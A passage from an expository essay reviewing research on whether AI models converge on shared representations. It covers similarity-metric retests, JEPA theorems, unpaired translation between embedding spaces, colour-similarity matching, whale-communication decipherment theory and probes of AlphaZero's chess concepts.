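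Even a minor technical choice can reverse the trend. Huh and colleagues had capped extreme values before comparing models. With the cap, the trends with model size halfway through the BLOOMZ models were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Without it, they were −1.00 and −0.92, so larger models looked less similar to vision models on both measures.

Shi and colleagues argue that the rival groups mostly applied tests of different strictness to the same networks. Two models that agree on all distances must also agree on all neighbours, but not the other way round. A larger sample with the same number of neighbours, k, is also a stricter test, because it compares the models over shorter distances. This explains why Koepke's scores fell, but it doesn't show that the models agree at those distances. In Shi's own tests, moving from a small sample to a large one reduced the overlap between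 the neighbours found by vision and language models by about nine-tenths, but barely changed the overlap between two copies of one language model trained from different random starting points.

Shi and colleagues tested whether language models merely stretch the distances found in vision models, in which case a single conversion curve would restore agreement. They fitted such curves to 136 pairs of models, but the curves explained almost nothing beyond what simple rescaling already had.

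Vision and language models were more similar than chance would predict in every retest, which is strong evidence for some similarity between them. The evidence that they are converging on a single representation is weak, because it depends on a trend that appears or disappears with the choice of layer, sample size and preprocessing.

### Networks before training

Shuffling shows what score to expect from unrelated networks, but not how much of the similarity comes from training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to language models from eight families. Fourteen trained models had an average CKA of 0.612 with one another. The same designs with random weights instead of trained ones scored 0.864.

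Excess width can't be the whole reason, because neighbour overlap, which width hardly affects, was also higher before training (0.592) than after (0.435). Shuffling would probably not remove the effect either, because untrained language models all receive the same sentences and process them in similar ways, so sentences that share words may well end up close together in all of them. Usama and Chang conclude that training makes language models diverge from a common starting point. Their result casts less doubt on the comparison between vision and language models. Pictures and captions enter those networks as entirely different numbers, so untrained versions would be much less likely to have similar representations.

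Usama and Chang also found that the models resembled each other most on problems they mostly got wrong. The average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the fourteen models solved, and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. Neighbour overlap showed the same pattern. These figures were not corrected for chance, and each group contained only about 200 problems, so the levels themselves mean little. The difference between the groups is more informative because they are similar in size. Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention thinly over the words of a hard problem, which leaves less room for their methods to differ, but their evidence for this is only a correlation.

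Mathematics was the exception, with models more alike on easy problems (0.89) than on hard ones (0.76). Usama and Chang think this is because arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways, like the small networks that add modulo 113.

Similarity also depended on the stage of the calculation. It was 0.875 in the layers before the point where researchers could first tell from a model's representations whether it would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after. Language models seem to take in a question in similar ways but work out their answers differently.

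### A proof and its assumptions

Huh and colleagues had offered a mathematical argument as well as measurements. Suppose the world is a series of separate events, and that each event has exactly one picture and one sentence. A common method of training teaches a network to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. In the ideal case, the similarity of two embeddings then equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information of the two events,

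PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If thunder and lightning each occur in 2 per cent of moments and occur together in 1 per cent, they coincide 25 times as often as they would by chance, and their PMI is log 25, or about 3.2. The picture of lightning has the same probability as the sentence about lightning, so a vision model and a language model will arrive at the same table of similarities. The argument fails where an event lacks a picture or a sentence. Huh and colleagues mention that nobody can photograph the thought "I believe in the freedom of speech".

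Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, proved a theorem about another family of training methods. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns from pairs of inputs called views. It has to give both views nearly the same embedding, and a further rule stops it from giving every input the same one. The theorem makes these assumptions:

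- The world has a finite number of states, and every observation reveals the state completely.
- The pairs of pictures and the pairs of captions connect the same states equally often.
- Training finds the best possible solution, as if it had unlimited data.
- That solution is unique, apart from rotations of the whole map.

The proof is then that the vision model and the language model are given the same problem in different notation, so they have the same solutions, and their maps differ only by a rotation.

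Balestriero and LeCun therefore advise training on views that have only the scene in common, such as two photographs of it. Two crops of a single photograph are bad views because they also share its lighting and camera angle. A network may then use part of its embedding for the lighting, which corresponds to nothing in a caption. Balestriero and LeCun also class the training of ordinary language models, which predict the next word of a document, as a case of bad views.

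In their experiments, a text model with 109 million adjustable numbers, trained on pairs of texts about the same image, scored 0.184 on the original 1,024-picture test. The best ordinary language model they tested, about 660 times larger, scored 0.154. On the same texts, next-word prediction needed 42 times as many examples as training with good views to reach the same score. Increasing a model's size is therefore not the only way to increase similarity, and may be a slow one. The text model never received a picture, but the pairing gave it information about pictures, because someone had to know which texts belonged to the same one. The test also measures only coarse agreement.

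Xin Li (2026) objects in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* that the assumption of a unique solution fails if both views always show exactly the same state. For example, if a world has three equally common scenes and the networks give each scene a single number, the rule against giving everything the same embedding requires the numbers to average 0 and their squares to average 1.

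| Scene | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| beach | 1.22 | 0.71 |
| forest | −1.22 | 0.71 |
| street | 0 | −1.41 |

Networks A and B each give two photographs of the same beach the same number, so both are perfect by that measure. But A puts the beach and the forest at opposite ends of its scale, while B gives them the same number, so no rotation turns one map into the other. Larger worlds have far more of these incompatible solutions.

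The theorem becomes informative again if the pairs sometimes connect different scenes. Suppose each pair consists of successive views from a walk, and walkers often pass from the beach into the forest but never onto the street. Network B then does better, because it gives the beach and the forest the same number. Balestriero and LeCun allow for such pairs in their definitions and prove that the solution is unique if some patterns of connection are clearly stronger than the rest. The theorem therefore depends on the world having structure of its own and on the training pairs revealing that structure.

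Their experiments don't meet the assumptions exactly, as they acknowledge, because a caption describes only part of a photograph. Leaving out detail may even help, since people describe different beaches in the same words, which could connect scenes that would otherwise stay separate. Li accepts the experiments as evidence that good views help, but not that the theorem explains why.

### Molecules, materials and simulated ropes

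People make both pictures and captions for other people, but atoms behave the same way whoever studies them. Models of matter therefore come closer to testing the hope of communicating through shared physics. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, published in December 2025 by Sathya Edamadaka and colleagues at MIT, compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some models receive a molecule as a string of letters, others as a diagram of atoms and bonds or as the atoms' positions in space. Protein models may receive only the protein's sequence of building blocks.

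Models with different inputs and training data represented small molecules in very similar ways. Among models that calculate the forces between atoms, the more accurate ones were more alike, while the weak ones differed in many ways. Huh and colleagues had found the same pattern among vision models.

The convergence broke down when the researchers used structures very unlike those in the training data. Nearly all the models fell back on representations that contained little information about the structures. These representations still resembled each other because they had all lost the same details. Something similar may have happened with Usama and Chang's language models, which were most alike on the problems they failed. A high similarity score is good evidence of shared knowledge only if the models are also accurate on the items compared.

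The models of matter also share more than their subject, since many are trained on calculations that use the same approximations to quantum mechanics, and chemists chose which molecules to include. The results are still better evidence for Minsky's view than those from pictures and captions, because a molecule written as a string of letters looks nothing like the same molecule written as a set of atomic positions.

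In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained systems to predict what would happen next in a physics simulation when a robot pushed a block, pulled a rope or moved through a maze. Each system combined a fixed, ready-made vision network with a predictor that learned from the simulation. The predictors all had the same design, but the vision networks differed. After one round of training, the predictors in different systems were mostly less alike than the vision networks that fed them. By the tenth round, their similarity had often risen again. The predictors had therefore not simply inherited this similarity from the vision networks, and they had the behaviour of the simulated objects in common.

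One system's predictor stayed unlike the others. Its vision network was a ResNet, an older design than the transformers in the other systems. Weak performance could explain the difference, since the system was the worst at four of the five tasks and the hypothesis predicts convergence only among capable models. But in the maze it did about as well as some of the transformer systems, and its predictor still differed from theirs. A different type of vision network may therefore lead to a different representation even when the world and the skill are the same.

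### One reality or shared data

These explanations are hard to separate in the case of colour. Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are from how often they appear together in photographs, and compared the result with the arrangement of colours in a language model trained only on text. Both resembled the way people perceive colour. This could be because photographs and text both reflect the same fact about the world. It could also be because both depend on human vision, since engineers give cameras three kinds of colour sensor to match the three kinds of receptor in human eyes, and writers describe the colours they see. An animal with four kinds of colour receptor might arrange the colours of the same objects differently.

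The probabilities in the PMI formula raise the same difficulty. They are frequencies in the training data, and people photograph weddings far more often than car parks. If a vision model and a language model both learn that cakes go with white dresses, they have learned something true about human life, but an alien probe photographing the Earth at random would collect quite different statistics. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias among researchers, who often try to make AI systems resemble people and favour designs that suit the available computer chips.

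*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) addresses this gap between data and reality by recommending a more modest reading, in which networks may come to share a statistical model of whatever produced their observations. It also warns that some of the similarity may come from accidental correlations. Real pairs reliably score higher than pairs with shuffled captions, which is good evidence against pure accident, but this test can't rule out a correlation that exists in both sets of data because the same people produced them.

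Another objection is that the hypothesis doesn't make clear what representations converge on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings share structure, but argues that representations can't converge on a statistical model of reality in Huh and colleagues' sense, because such a model is not itself a representation. This is a fair criticism of the slogan. It is weaker against the mathematical argument, in which the networks converge on a definite table of similarities, though that table describes only an idealised world.

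To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary the world independently of everything else. They could build two simulated worlds with different laws, such as one where objects attract each other and one where they repel each other. In each world, they would train several networks with different designs, some with cameras and some with a sense like sonar. The networks should choose their own movements, so that no person decides what they observe. The researchers would then compare all the networks on scenes that can occur in both worlds.

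If a shared reality explains the similarity, a camera network should resemble a sonar network from the same world more than a camera network from a world with different laws. If shared senses and designs explain it, the two camera networks should resemble each other more. Li and Ma's group tested different vision networks within each simulated world, but did not compare networks trained under different laws.

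The retests also suggest that researchers would have to choose the layers and preprocessing in advance, use enough scenes to test fine distinctions, and subtract the similarity of untrained networks. They would also need a shuffled control that preserves how gradually the data change over time. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) compared models of the pictures in a television series with models of brain recordings from people watching it. In one family of brain models, the similarity grew with model size. But it grew about as fast when the researchers shifted the recording in time so that it no longer matched the programme. Brain activity and television scenes both change gradually, and the larger models picked up more of that smoothness. An ordinary shuffle would have destroyed the smoothness and made the match look more meaningful than it was.

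Researchers can't change the laws of physics outside a simulation, so they would have to change everything else. For models of matter, this could mean training one group on X-ray measurements and another on chemical reactions, with no calculations in common, and comparing them on materials absent from both groups' training data. The comparison would be valid only where both groups still made accurate predictions.

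## Translating between models without paired examples

The similarity scores in these retests all depend on paired data. In a harder test, researchers hide the pairs and have a program work them out from the two maps alone. This is the closest machine learning comes to reading a message without a bilingual text, and researchers can check the result against the hidden pairs.

### Words without a dictionary

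The earliest tests used single words. A program can make a map of a language from a large collection of text by placing words close together if they appear in similar contexts. By 2018 several groups had shown that they could rotate the map of one language until it fitted the map of another, and so produce a dictionary without any translated text. This worked for English and Spanish, but Søgaard and colleagues found that it failed for languages more distant from English, such as Finnish and Hungarian.

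In *Accessing Higher Dimensions for Unsupervised Word Translation*, Wang (2023) solved these cases by working directly with counts of which words occur near each other and capping the extreme values. Texts from different sources were harder. The older method failed on all six such combinations that Wang tried. The new method translated at least half of the common words correctly in four of them, but it could not match English Wikipedia with the Hungarian or Finnish proceedings of the European Parliament. Both languages were easy when the English text also came from the Parliament, so differences in subject matter were a bigger obstacle than differences between the languages.

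### Four demands on a translator

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) moved from words to whole passages. They imagine a thief who has stolen a database of embeddings. The thief can't run the model that produced them, but knows the texts are in English and has another embedding model. By translating the stolen embeddings into that model's space, the thief could learn what the texts are about. Their translator, vec2vec, learns from two sets of embeddings, one from each model, made from different texts.

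It consists mainly of small neural networks called adapters. One adapter takes embeddings from model A into a common space, and another does the same for model B. A shared network processes whatever arrives there, and two more adapters take the result out again into either model's space. Training adjusts all of these parts to meet four demands:

1. Translated embeddings must look like genuine ones. A separate network, the discriminator, learns to tell embeddings translated from A apart from genuine embeddings in B, while the adapters learn to fool it. Further discriminators do the same job in the other direction and in the common space.
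2. An embedding that goes from A into the common space and straight back to A must return unchanged.
3. An embedding that goes from A to B and then back to A must also return unchanged.
4. Any two embeddings must be as similar after translation as they were before.

The first three demands can't rule out every mistake. Suppose the translator puts passages about cats where model B has passages about buses, and vice versa. If there are equally many of each, the translated passages may look right as a whole, and translating them back undoes the swap. But the passages about cats are now far from those about dogs, which breaks the fourth demand. The fourth isn't enough on its own either, because any rotation would satisfy it. For one pair of models, Jha and colleagues removed the third demand, the fourth, and the discriminators in the common space, one at a time, and each time the translator did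 about as badly as chance.

### Successes and failures

They tested each translator on new texts, usually in batches of 8,192. The translator converted each text's embedding from A to B, then ranked all the genuine B embeddings in the batch by how close they were to the result. A perfect translator would always rank the same text's embedding first, while guessing would give it an average rank of about 4,096. The table shows some of the results, with "general" meaning questions and answers like those in the training data.

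| Models | Texts | Right partner ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stella to GTR | General | 100% | 1.1 |
| E5 to GTR | General | 82% | 2.6 |
| Stella to GTR | Medical records | 56% | 18 |
| E5 to GTR | Medical records | 1% | 1,030 |
| Granite to CLIP | General | 35% | 227 |
| GTE to CLIP | General | 0% | 3,233 |
| GTE to GTR, a million GTE embeddings for training | General | 92% | 2.7 |
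| GTE to GTR, 10,000 GTE embeddings for training | General | 1% | 1,462 |

CLIP learned from pictures with captions, and the other models learned from text. Every row pairs models from different families. Jha and colleagues also report scores of 99 or 100 per cent between GTE, E5 and Stella, but all three are based on an older model called BERT. Their embeddings are so similar that comparing them without translation gives much the same scores.

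The results on medical records are poor but well above chance, and even imprecise translations can be useful. Jha and colleagues translated the embeddings of 50 emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company, and used a program to reconstruct the texts. For some pairs of models, a language model classified up to 80 per cent of the reconstructions as revealing information about the original, such as a name or a date.

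The training was unreliable. Between two models of the same family, 14 of 15 runs reached 80 per cent correct in the time allowed, but between unrelated models only 3 of 15 did. Jha and colleagues therefore trained several translators for each pair of models and reported the best. Without known pairs of texts, it is not obvious how the thief would choose among them. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) reported averages for this reason. In its tests on general texts, vec2vec on average ranked about 41 per cent of the candidates ahead of the right one, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

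The two models also had far more in common than two unrelated minds would. Both had learned from large amounts of English text. The two sets of training embeddings came from different texts, but Jha and colleagues drew both from Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people asked and answers from Wikipedia, so the same subjects came up about equally often in each. The researchers used the tweets and medical records only for testing, after the translator had learned from matching sources. Wang's results for words suggest that the translator would have worked poorly if one set had come from an encyclopedia and the other from parliamentary proceedings. The embeddings may also reflect a passage's length or choice of words, which would help to match two English models but not an English model with an alien one.

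### Landmarks and a rotation

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaces the adapters and discriminators with a much simpler method. It first sorts each model's embeddings into 20 clusters, which probably correspond to recurring themes. It then measures how similar the clusters within each model are to one another, and looks for the pairing of clusters across the two models that makes these similarities agree best. There are more than two billion billion possible pairings, so the program starts with a guess, improves it step by step, and repeats the process from many different guesses. The matched clusters then serve as anchors, which the method has found without paired examples.

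The program repeats this 30 times with new clusters, because some of the matches will be wrong. It then describes every text by its similarity to all the anchors and pairs it with the average of the 50 texts in the other map whose descriptions are most like its own. From these rough pairs it calculates the rotation that best carries one map onto the other. After rotating the map, it can find better pairs and use them to calculate a better rotation. It repeats this for 50 to 100 rounds.

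With 60,000 passages in all, instead of 2 million, this method ranked the right partner first for 96 to 100 per cent of the test texts. It takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics chip. It failed occasionally, and only on one pair of models, but even then it was right about 90 per cent of the time.

The rotation is more informative than the speed. A flexible network like vec2vec might bend two rather different maps until they fit, but a rotation preserves the distances between texts, so it can work only if the two maps already have similar shapes. (Dar's final transformation is an average of several rotations, so it can deviate slightly from a pure one.) The fit is still far from exact. After Dar subtracted the average embedding, which all texts share, a translated GTR embedding typically pointed about 60 degrees away from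 its partner in GTE. That is close enough to pick out one text among thousands, because two random directions in 768 dimensions are almost always about 90 degrees apart.

Not all models are related by a rotation. In *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on the same small pictures of clothes, but with different assumptions about how the representations should be spread out. Even the best rotation, found using the true pairs, matched only 7 per cent of the pictures. Text embedding models may fit together so neatly partly because their makers train them in similar ways.

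### When only one matching fits

None of these methods proves that the matching it finds is unique. Syrota's group at the Technical University of Denmark worked out when a matching is unique. They assume that both models describe the same source of data, that neither gives two different items the same representation, and that the distance between any two items is the same in both models.

The last assumption is hard to meet because two models may stretch their maps differently. Syrota and colleagues therefore measure the distance between two representations by moving along a line from one to the other and adding up how much the picture that the model would produce changes on the way. Two models that can both reproduce the pictures should agree on this distance, however distorted their maps are. For the clothes, the two models' distances had a correlation above 0.97 when measured this way,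 but only 0.61 when measured directly on the map. With the new distances and a translator that could bend, the researchers matched 87 per cent of the clothes without any paired examples.

Their theorem states that the matching is unique exactly when the data have no symmetry. A symmetry here is a rearrangement of the data that keeps all distances the same and moves crowded regions only onto equally crowded ones. The proof is short:

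- Suppose the data have a symmetry. Rearrange the data by it first and then apply the correct translation. The result also preserves every distance and every crowded region, so nobody can tell it from the correct translation without pairs.
- Suppose instead that two different translations both fit perfectly. Go from A to B by one of them and return by the other. Some items end up in a new place, but all distances and crowds are the same as before, so the data have a symmetry.

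Syrota and colleagues illustrate this with three spheres, which we can think of as globes with the data as their inhabitants. One model has the globe in its original orientation, and the other has it rotated by an unknown amount.

| Where the inhabitants live | Symmetries | Can a program work out the turn? |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly all over the globe | Every rotation and reflection | No |
| Around one city | Rotations about the axis through the city, and reflections that leave the city in place | Only where the city has gone |
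| Around three cities of different sizes, not all on one great circle | None | Yes |

With random samples of points, the method recovered the rotation to within 5 degrees for the three cities but made large errors on the other two globes.

They also prove that exact symmetries are easily broken. Adding a village almost anywhere on the evenly populated globe removes most of them, and adding a few more removes the rest. In this sense, nearly all data have a unique matching. The result is encouraging, but a program with a limited sample may not notice a village. Some training methods also make the matching harder to find by spreading representations as evenly as possible over a sphere. Balestriero and LeCun, whose own method does something similar, prove that a program can't find the rotation between two such models from the average and overall spread of unpaired data, so it has to rely on finer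 detail.

The problem is much easier if both models have represented exactly the same items and only the order is lost. A program can then match the items even on the evenly populated globe, because three random points almost certainly form a triangle with sides of different lengths, which fits its copy in only one way. A decipherer would have this advantage with two copies of one star catalogue, but not with two libraries that merely cover the same subjects.

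### Lung cells and mirrored faces

Syrota and colleagues then tried their method on two models of human lung cells, each trained on different cells. Without pairs or labels, the method found a cell's own representation in the other model for up to 38 per cent of 10,000 new cells, where guessing would find one in 10,000. For about nine in ten cells, it found at least a cell of the right type. The common structure here comes from biology rather than from captions or sentences, although the same project had collected all the cells.

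Of 35 attempts to match two models of celebrity photographs, 28 succeeded. In the other seven, the translator matched nearly every face to its own mirror image. Two photographs remain about as similar when both are flipped from left to right, and a large collection of faces looks much the same when every picture is flipped. The data are therefore nearly symmetric, which creates a version of the Ozma problem.

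The matching can be unique only if left and right differ somehow in the photographs, perhaps in how people part their hair. Syrota and colleagues made better use of this difference by starting from a simpler problem, in which the program compares only the distribution of each face's distances to all the others. This made three more attempts succeed and caused none to fail. The seven attempts that still failed reversed only left and right, and preserved the distances, the crowded regions and the identity of each person almost perfectly.

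### Pictures and captions

In the experiments described so far, both models had the same kind of input. Matching pictures to text is harder. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* describes an early attempt in 2025 by Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers. They averaged the embeddings in each of ten categories, such as cats and lorries, and matched a vision model's ten averages with a language model's. There are only 3,628,800 possible pairings, so they could check every one. The best pairing was entirely correct for some models. A program that sorted pictures into categories on this basis got 51.1 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent by guessing.

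In October 2026 Schnaus and colleagues used a method that did not need the categories. It resembles Dar's but searches more thoroughly for the best pairing of clusters. They applied it to 21 combinations of a vision model and a language model, using ordinary photographs and captions. The table shows the average number of captions, out of 1,000, that were closer to a picture than its own caption was.

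| Method | Captions ahead of the right one |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 500 |
| mini-vec2vec | 223 |
| Schnaus and colleagues' method | 154 |
| The same, with captions from a different collection for training | 236 |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million pictures with their captions | 0.6 |

The original vec2vec generally performed close to chance. The new method does far better, but still far worse than CLIP. It gets the kind of scene or object right but not the particular picture. Schnaus and colleagues showed this by connecting their translator to an image generator trained only on pictures. Given a caption, it drew roughly the right kind of scene but often left out the details. This fits Koepke's finding that vision and language models share broad categories but little fine structure.

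The result with captions from a different collection is the most relevant to aliens, because there were no hidden pairs for the method to recover. The method still worked for most combinations of models. However, people had written both sets of captions to describe photographs. Schnaus and colleagues point out that much of the text on the web doesn't describe anything visible, and they expect such text to have less in common with pictures.

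They also found that CKA predicted how well their method worked. It accounted for 69 per cent of the variation across pairs of models from seven fields, including medicine, chemistry and astronomy. But calculating CKA requires paired examples, and nobody yet has a reliable way to tell from unpaired data alone whether two maps are similar enough to match. *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) proposes to make such matching more reliable by using collections of models instead of a single pair.

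### Ninety-three colours

Philosophers have long wondered whether one person's experience of red might be another's experience of green. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, treated part of this question as a matching problem. They showed people pairs drawn from 93 colours and asked how different the two looked, on a scale from 0 to 7. No one could judge all 4,371 pairs, so the researchers pooled many people's answers. A program then matched the colours of one group of 128 people with typical colour vision to those of a separate group of the same size, also with typical colour vision, using only the similarity ratings.

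Over 20 such divisions, the program matched an average of 51 per cent of the colours to themselves, compared with about 1 per cent for guessing. For 94 per cent, the right colour was among its five best candidates. The similarities between colours are evidently uneven enough to identify individual colours. If the colours had formed a perfectly even circle, the program could have rotated the circle and matched every red to a green with an equally good fit.

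The program could not match people with red–green colour blindness to people with typical vision, even though both groups had judged the same 93 colours. Colour-blind people can still tell blue from yellow and light from dark, but they lack some distinctions that people with typical vision make. This changed the pattern of similarities so much that the program could not use what the groups still shared.

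The same researchers also asked two language models to judge the colours, giving them as web colour codes (*Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, 2024). They compared the models' answers with those of 426 people with typical vision, and included LAB, a standard formula for colour differences, as a check.

| Compared with people with typical vision | Correlation of similarities | Colours matched correctly |
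|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB formula | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |

GPT-4 and the formula have almost the same correlation, yet the program could match nearly all the colours for GPT-4 and hardly any for the formula. It also matched fewer colours for the formula than for GPT-3.5, even though the formula has the higher correlation. We therefore can't tell from a high correlation whether two structures can be matched without labels.

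GPT-4 had learned from human writing, which includes many descriptions of colours and their codes, so its success mainly shows that people's judgements leave a detailed trace in what they write. Kawakita and colleagues regard a match between two people as necessary, but not sufficient, for them to have the same experiences. Two people's experiences could differ while the similarities among each person's experiences were the same, and this test could not detect the difference.

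### What a whale would plausibly say

All these methods need two maps of similar shape. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) consider how to translate the conversations of sperm whales, which are probably about different things from ours. They count a translator as good if it gives the translations that a hypothetical mermaid fluent in both English and whale would give.

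In place of a bilingual text, the decipherer uses knowledge of what is plausible to say. A language model can supply this knowledge because it assigns a probability to any piece of text. For example, GPT-3 assigned a sentence about a calf nursing from its mother more than a thousand times the probability of the same sentence about its father. The decipherer runs all the recorded whale messages through many possible translators and keeps the one whose output is most plausible overall.

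A translation mistake may go unnoticed in a single message, but it tends to make later text less plausible. Suppose a translator turns the whale word for "reef" into "ocean basin". A whale could plausibly say it has just returned from the ocean basin, but if it then mentions all the turtles there, the text becomes less plausible, since turtles don't live in the deep ocean. In one example of this kind, the consistently wrong version was about a thousand times less probable than the right one. The translator could also replace "turtles" with another word, but then it would have to change everything that whales say about turtles.

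Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the principle with a reader who knows no Welsh but has three Welsh sentences and knows four facts about which sea creatures eat which others.

| Welsh sentences | Known facts |
|---|---|
| *bwytaodd siarc siarc* | Sharks eat sharks |
| *bwytaodd siarc eog* | Sharks eat salmon |
| *bwytaodd eog bennog* | Salmon eat herring |
| | Herring eat small crustaceans |

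*Bwytaodd* is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only sharks eat their own kind, so *siarc* is a shark. The only other animal that occurs with sharks is the salmon, so *eog* is a salmon and *bennog* must be a herring. Without the sentence about sharks eating sharks, *siarc*, *eog* and *bennog* could equally be salmon, herring and crustaceans, because each animal eats the next in both sets.

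They then prove how well this works for large, randomly generated sets of facts. One source of error shrinks as the decipherer collects more sentences. The other doesn't, and is roughly proportional to

log n / (a²d),

where n is the number of things we have words for, d is the average number of facts about each of them, and a is the degree to which the whales' facts agree with ours, from 0 to 1. If the agreement is half as good, the decipherer needs four times as many facts about each thing. A rich language is therefore easier to translate than a poor one, much as a globe with many cities is easier to orient than a bare one.

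Their other model needs no grammar, only some messages that make no sense in either language, such as "I died three times tomorrow". Suppose that a tenth of all possible messages are nonsense and that we have a million possible translators. One that gets half of all messages wrong will turn about one message in 20 into nonsense. Its chance of translating 100 messages without producing any nonsense is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, so up to 6,000 such translators might remain. After 500 messages the chance is less than one in a hundred billion, so almost certainly none of them are left. The correct translator never produces nonsense, so it will always be kept.

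This calculation is right if the nonsense is scattered at random, as the model assumes. Random nonsense has no symmetry, so every bad translator eventually produces some and can be ruled out. Real nonsense may be more orderly, in which case a translator that swapped left and right might go undetected however many messages it translated. The theory guarantees only that the recordings contain enough information to identify the best translator, not that anyone could find it in a reasonable time. Goldwasser and colleagues tested the theory on artificial languages, some with only nine or ten words, and not on whales.

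### Concepts with no counterpart

The theory offers little help with concepts that we lack. In the model with facts about animals, we have a word for everything the whales can mention. But sperm whales find their way by sonar, and English has few words for what that is like. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the mermaid might translate a conversation about it as "(something about echolocation)".

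A translator between embeddings would give us roughly the same thing. Suppose a model of animal calls has a region for a kind of echo that no person has ever distinguished. A rotation has to put this region somewhere on our map, perhaps near sound and distance, and further from food. We would learn what the concept is close to, and perhaps when the animals use it, but we could not tell two such echoes apart if our map had only one place for both.

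People can understand a concept surprisingly well by knowing how it relates to others. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that some people who have been blind from birth understand verbs of seeing as accurately as sighted people do. But blind people learn these words from sighted speakers, who use them in shared situations and can correct mistakes, while a decipherer with only a map has no one to teach them this way.

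A missing concept can also spoil the translation of concepts that both sides have, as it did for the colour-blind group. The theorem of Syrota's group does not apply in such cases either, because it requires each model to distinguish every item from the others. The theorem on natural latents is more hopeful, since it guarantees that our concepts of this type have a counterpart in a better predictor's model. Shared and broad concepts are therefore the most likely to carry over, while a superhuman system's own concepts would at best be placed approximately among ours.

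### Noticing a consistent mistake

Goldwasser and colleagues end with the case of two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. Fluent output is some evidence against gross errors, because a translator that makes many unrelated mistakes will soon produce nonsense, but it is no evidence against a mistake that follows a symmetry, like the mirrored faces.

The simplest precaution is to repeat the matching from different starting points. Running Syrota's method on the faces 35 times would give two kinds of answer that are mirror images of each other. This would reveal the near-symmetry, but not which answer was right. Most runs were correct in this case, but that isn't guaranteed. If every run made the same mistake, repeating the matching would not expose it.

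A program can also score its own matchings by how well the two maps fit. Balestriero and LeCun used such a score to choose among five runs of Schnaus's method on their own text models, and they selected the best run in all six tests. Even the best runs ranked the right partner first for only 13.5 to 36.2 per cent of items. The score is useful when bad runs fit badly, but much less so for mirrored faces, which fit almost as well as the right ones.

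A few known pairs are far more effective. One person with a scar on the left cheek, recognised in both models, would expose the mirrored translation. Syrota and colleagues show that if a translation preserves distances, fixing it completely takes only one more pair than the number of dimensions in which the data vary. With 20 pairs of pictures and captions, Schnaus and colleagues' method did at least as well as five of seven rival methods that had 1,000. It relied mostly on shared structure and used the pairs to resolve the remaining ambiguity.

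In place of paired examples, biologists can check a translation of whale calls against events outside the conversation. If a translator renders a call as "dive", they can watch whether the whales dive, as Quine's linguist watched for rabbits. Researchers with two neural networks can do better by giving both the same input. But nobody can label inputs for a concept that people lack, so researchers would have to test its translation by checking whether a person who learns the concept from it can predict or do something that was impossible before.

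## Reading chess and genome models that outperform people

DeepMind's AlphaZero makes such a test possible for chess. The program learned only by playing against itself, and it plays far better than any person. Researchers can give it and human players the same positions. If AlphaZero's network contains human concepts, they came from the game or the network's design, not from human players.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

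AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For a given position, the network estimates who will win and which moves are promising. The search uses these estimates to explore many continuations before the program moves. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human concepts in the network alone.

They needed concepts that a computer could label. Stockfish 8, an older chess program, has handwritten formulas for such things as king safety, threats and the mobility of the pieces. The researchers added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They applied all these formulas to positions from human games and recorded the 16,384 numbers with which each layer of AlphaZero's network represented the same positions. For each concept they then fitted a probe, a simple formula that predicts the concept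 from the representation:

ĉ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b.

Here the z's are the numbers in the representation, and the researchers adjust the weights w and the constant b to bring the prediction ĉ close to the true value c. A penalty on the weights leaves most of them at zero, so the probe can't work out anything very complicated for itself. Its score on new positions is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

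where c̄ is the average value of the concept. If three positions have true values of 1, 2 and 3 and the probe predicts 1.5, 2 and 2.5, the two sums are 0.5 and 2, so r² is 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

For Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, r² rose above 0.75 by the tenth of the network's 20 main layers. Other probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. Many concepts began to appear after about 32,000 of the million training steps, and a second training run gave similar results. Probes that used the raw board did worse on many concepts. The network can't add information that the board lacks, so the improvement means that it has made the concepts easier to extract, which the natural latents theorem doesn't guarantee.

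Some concepts, many of them about pawns, had low scores throughout. The penalty may be part of the reason, because a board usually has more pawns than any other kind of piece, and a probe that can use only a few numbers may miss some of them.

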